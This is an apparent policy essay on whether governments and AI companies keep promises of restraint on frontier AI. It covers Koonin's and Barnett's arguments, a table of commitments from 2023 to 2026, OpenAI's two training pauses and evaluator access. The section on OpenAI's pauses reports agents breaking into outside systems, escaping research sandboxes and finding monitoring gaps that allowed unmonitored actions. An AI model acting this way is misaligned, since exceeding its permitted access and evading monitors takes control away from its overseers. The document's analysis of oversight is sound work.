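In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former under secretary of energy, calls the politics of sustained restraint on AI development "probably unsustainable" for any American government. He thinks nuclear restraint was comparatively easy to defend because the weapons are mainly useful for mass destruction, whereas limits on AI would mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields. He expects doctors, farmers and teachers to oppose such limits along with technology companies, and thinks these opponents would be too numerous and vocal for any administration to resist indefinitely.

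Public hostility to AI doesn't change his mind. He argues that the public objects mostly to how people use AI and how much energy it consumes, and that few critics want the United States to leave the frontier of AI development. The polls and ballot measures of 2026 largely support him on this.

Koonin also rejects the popular comparison between AI supervision and bank supervision. Banks accept examiners because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer that disliked its supervisors could move abroad, spread its work across several countries or publish its models.

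Koonin is right that publication takes very little time and can't be undone. Moving a frontier developer abroad would be much harder. Barnett reports that most AI chips are in American data centers and that a small number of large sites hold most of the world's AI computing power. A company that left would need chips that Washington can refuse to export, and many of its staff might stay behind. Koonin's remark that a credit card and a cloud account are enough applies to building a capable model, but not a frontier one. Continued progress in algorithms would strengthen his argument each year.

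Barnett sees the same political dangers and also rates how hard each would be to reverse. He classes the influence of AI companies as "reversible" and society's dependence on AI as "difficult". History gives some support to the first rating, since governments have broken up monopolies and industries have lost political allies after scandals. Reversing dependence would mean hospitals, employers and armies giving up systems they had reorganized around. But the ratings are Barnett's own judgment, and he doesn't show how anyone would reverse the companies' influence.

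In Barnett's table of how the dangers interact, company influence worsens the effects of society's dependence. Companies could therefore use a few years of political strength to create a dependence that outlasts their influence. A government that wants to keep the option of restraint thus has a reason to act while most people could still manage without the next model.

Barnett's main reply to arguments like Koonin's is that governments could cap training but let people keep using existing models. This would remove much of the immediate cost that Koonin describes, but not the loss to investors who have paid for better models. It would also work only if governments acted before developers trained a model too dangerous to leave in use. After that, governments would have to monitor the chips that run models as well as those that train them.

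Koonin favors more limited measures. Developers would document their models' abilities and failures for a government body, and countries would make international agreements on narrow uses, such as AI that designs biological weapons or attacks nuclear command systems. Governments could keep these agreements more easily because few companies earn money from the forbidden activities. The agreements would not slow frontier AI development, which he thinks American companies should continue to lead.

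### Can companies make a promise stronger?

The worked example treats companies only as a source of risk, but they could also make a promise more believable, for example through licensing. A company that has spent heavily to qualify for a license has a reason to defend the system against repeal and to report unlicensed competitors. This would give the promise organized supporters after the politicians who made it had left office. But licensed companies would benefit more from the barrier to newcomers than from the limit on training. They might defend the licensing system while lobbying to raise the limit, and a rival government that cared about the limit would gain little from their support.

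Placing chips abroad could give American companies a strong reason to lobby Washington to keep its promise. They own most of the chips that Patell and Guest's proposal would put at risk, so their shareholders would lose money if Washington broke the promise and the host country seized the chips. But the companies would also demand compensation for the risk, and they would probably oppose the arrangement at first.

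Companies can also act as auditors. Cloud providers already see who is running very large computing jobs, and specialist firms could check developers' records. A foreign government would have good reason to distrust an auditor that depended on the audited company for its income or on Washington for its access. Barnett suggests resident inspectors like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at American reactors. For an international promise, some inspectors would have to come from the other country. Even then, inspecting known data centers would not rule out an undeclared one.

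Private employees may be more valuable as witnesses to the government's own conduct. A state laboratory can require secrecy from everyone it employs, but researchers at private companies change jobs, talk to journalists and sometimes sign public letters against their employers' interests. Barnett notes that few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited them for a secret program would have trouble hiding their absence. He also recommends legal protection for whistleblowers. That protection would have to cover disclosures about the government as well as employers, and officials who handle classified work would resist this.

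In the invented example, adding three companies that each have a 3% chance of breach lowers the chance of full compliance from 80%, for the government alone, to 73%. The companies' employees and auditors would offset this if they made secret government cheating difficult enough to raise the rival's trust in the government from 80% to about 88%. If trust rose further, the promise would be more believable than one from a government that did all the building itself.

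## How have promises of restraint held up so far?

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made enough promises about frontier AI to compare this reasoning with what they did. Most are promises companies made about their own work, which are not restraint in the strict sense. Only Biden's executive order placed a legal duty on developers. The table shows where the promises stood in early December 2026.

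| Promise | Made by | Form | Who could enforce it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release and share safety information (July 2023) | Seven companies at the White House | Voluntary statement | Nobody directly | Companies reported progress; it never limited training |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind (Sept. 2023) | Anthropic | Company policy | Anthropic | Dropped in February 2026 |
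| Make developers report very large training runs (Oct. 2023) | President Biden | Executive order | Commerce Department | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Publish risk thresholds and stay below them (May 2024) | 16 companies at Seoul | Voluntary statement | Nobody directly | Most leading US developers published policies |
| Pause some training (Aug. 2026) | OpenAI | Announcement | OpenAI | Two weeks; largest planned run restarted August 28 |
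| Give outside evaluators employee-like access (Sept. 2026) | Anthropic | Chief executive's essay | Anthropic | Began in October, with heavy redactions |
| The same (Sept. 2026) | OpenAI | Chief executive's public pledge | OpenAI | A narrower pilot began in November |
| Pause training and internal use of the most capable models (Sept. 2026) | OpenAI | Announcement | OpenAI | Ended October 1, after 11 days |
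| Hold talks on AI risks and set up an incident channel (Sept. 25, 2026) | United States and China | Parallel announcements | Neither side | Leaders met in November; no limits agreed |
| Accept four layers of controls and audits (Sept. 29, 2026) | Six companies, with Trump | Voluntary accord | Nobody directly | First deadlines on December 31 |

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The July 2023 commitments were the easiest to keep. In a progress report that October, OpenAI (2023) said it had published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, for its image model DALL-E 3. It had also promised to join a body that would develop shared safety standards, and did so by founding the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board that approved the release of powerful models but did not decide whether to train them.

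Biden's order required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and describe how they protected their models' weights. Because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, Biden did not need a vote in Congress. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office. The Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on his first day. The Senate's 2025 testing bill and the FRONTIER Act both use the order's threshold.

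The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were, on paper, the strongest that companies have made together. The signatories agreed to set thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own compliance.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises safeguards based on a model's capability. A model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

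### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a similar promise eight months before Seoul. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into safety levels and set protections for each level. The policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its protections. This pledge applied whether or not Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, though a later revision allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

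Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's chief science officer's objection to unilateral commitments is a serious one, because a company that stops alone may let less careful developers take the lead. But this was just as true in 2023. The pledge was probably easier to make then because Anthropic's models were far from the thresholds that would trigger a pause.

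The new version could soon be tested too. In November the nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi newsletter, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the study estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy.

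Anthropic would find it awkward to claim that it is behind, given its commercial success this year. But the company decides whether its lead is significant, so an outsider could struggle to tell whether it had broken the revised promise. A failure to pause under the 2023 wording would have been easier to recognize.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, both times after its agents had reached systems they were supposed to stay out of. On August 18, about four weeks after it traced the Hugging Face break-in to its agents, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. This kind of training rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of this kind until August 28.

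The September pause was shorter but covered more work. OpenAI halted training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore started about September 20, although NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident itself to September 2.

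Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. The company says it fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and barred internet access during frontier training. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

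Outsiders could not confirm that the repairs were good enough. On October 22, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

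The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and neither stopped all of OpenAI's work. They set the company back far less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants would, and they gave it time to close security holes that had exposed it to legal trouble. In November California sued OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

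The pauses suggest that a developer can stop and restart a large training program without much technical difficulty, but they do not show that a government could make one do so. OpenAI chose what to stop and decided when the danger had passed. A government would have to define the forbidden work in advance and apply the rule to developers that had suffered no incident. It would also have to check that they obeyed, and perhaps keep the pause in place after they insisted that the problem was solved.

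### Access for outside evaluators

Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to keeping the September pledge on evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Accenture is less convincing as an independent judge. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

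METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far of what such access can produce. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it, but a foreign government would still have to take METR's word for much of the report.

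OpenAI announced its own pilot on November 16, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its team will stay only six weeks.

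METR's part is also smaller than it proposed in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that the work would be "less expansive" than that proposal. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the concession is in OpenAI's own announcement.

The terms give assessors some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

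Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the pilot to its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the earlier pledge. The Accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI could point to a weaker promise that it was keeping.

### The White House Accord

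Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, sets out four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
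- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

This resembles how public companies oversee their accounts, except that no law requires it. The Accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. A company can therefore pick its own auditor and help decide what counts as passing. None of the four layers requires a company to stop training while it fixes a problem.

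The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may offer one indirect means of enforcement. It can act against companies that deceive the public, which might include breaking a published promise, and it has already opened an investigation of the industry. But the commission's chairman also helps lead the task force putting the Accord into effect, so to enforce a promise he would have to turn a cooperative arrangement into a prosecution.

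On December 3 the signatories met that task force and accepted several deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will implement the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. It will at least be obvious which companies miss these deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised outside evaluators before they signed, so the other four will be a better test of whether the Accord changes anything.

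### The dialogue with China

The promise between Washington and Beijing requires even less, since neither government's announcement limits what either country may build. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese version said "in November".

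Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. There appear to be no reports of a separate session of the dialogue.

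Bessent said afterward that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The promise covers the use of AI, but not its development.

The talks have survived some strain. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The leaders still met and spoke warmly of each other. The dialogue doesn't require either side to give up anything, so neither had much reason to abandon it.

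### Which explanation fits best?

Legal force has not reliably made promises last longer. Biden's executive order had legal force but was revoked in under fifteen months, while the voluntary commitments of July 2023 outlived it, at least on paper. But executive orders are unusually easy to revoke, and the table includes no statute or ratified treaty for comparison. A statute might have lasted longer, though even the European Union has delayed parts of its AI Act.

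A change of government fully explains the end of Biden's order but none of the other outcomes, because Trump was president throughout the period when Anthropic weakened its pledge and OpenAI narrowed its evaluator program.

Companies tend to promise restraint after incidents. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed one, and the Accord's language about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed models that got out of their test environments. But the restraint seems to weaken once a company believes it has fixed the particular fault. OpenAI resumed work after 11 days without waiting for outsiders to confirm its repairs.

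Competition best explains how fully parties keep their promises. Anthropic made its pause depend on having a lead and withheld METR's evidence because it might help rivals. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. The promises that have lasted most easily, such as the 2023 commitments and the talks with China, put the parties at little disadvantage to their competitors, as the theory of credible commitment would predict.

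This conclusion rests on very little evidence. Six of the ten promises are less than four months old, and five were made by OpenAI or Anthropic alone. The effects of competition and cost are also hard to separate, because nobody in the table has yet kept an expensive promise while a rival was free to ignore it. No government has tried to enforce a promise that applied to all the leading developers at once, which would remove much of their excuse that competition forced them to break it.
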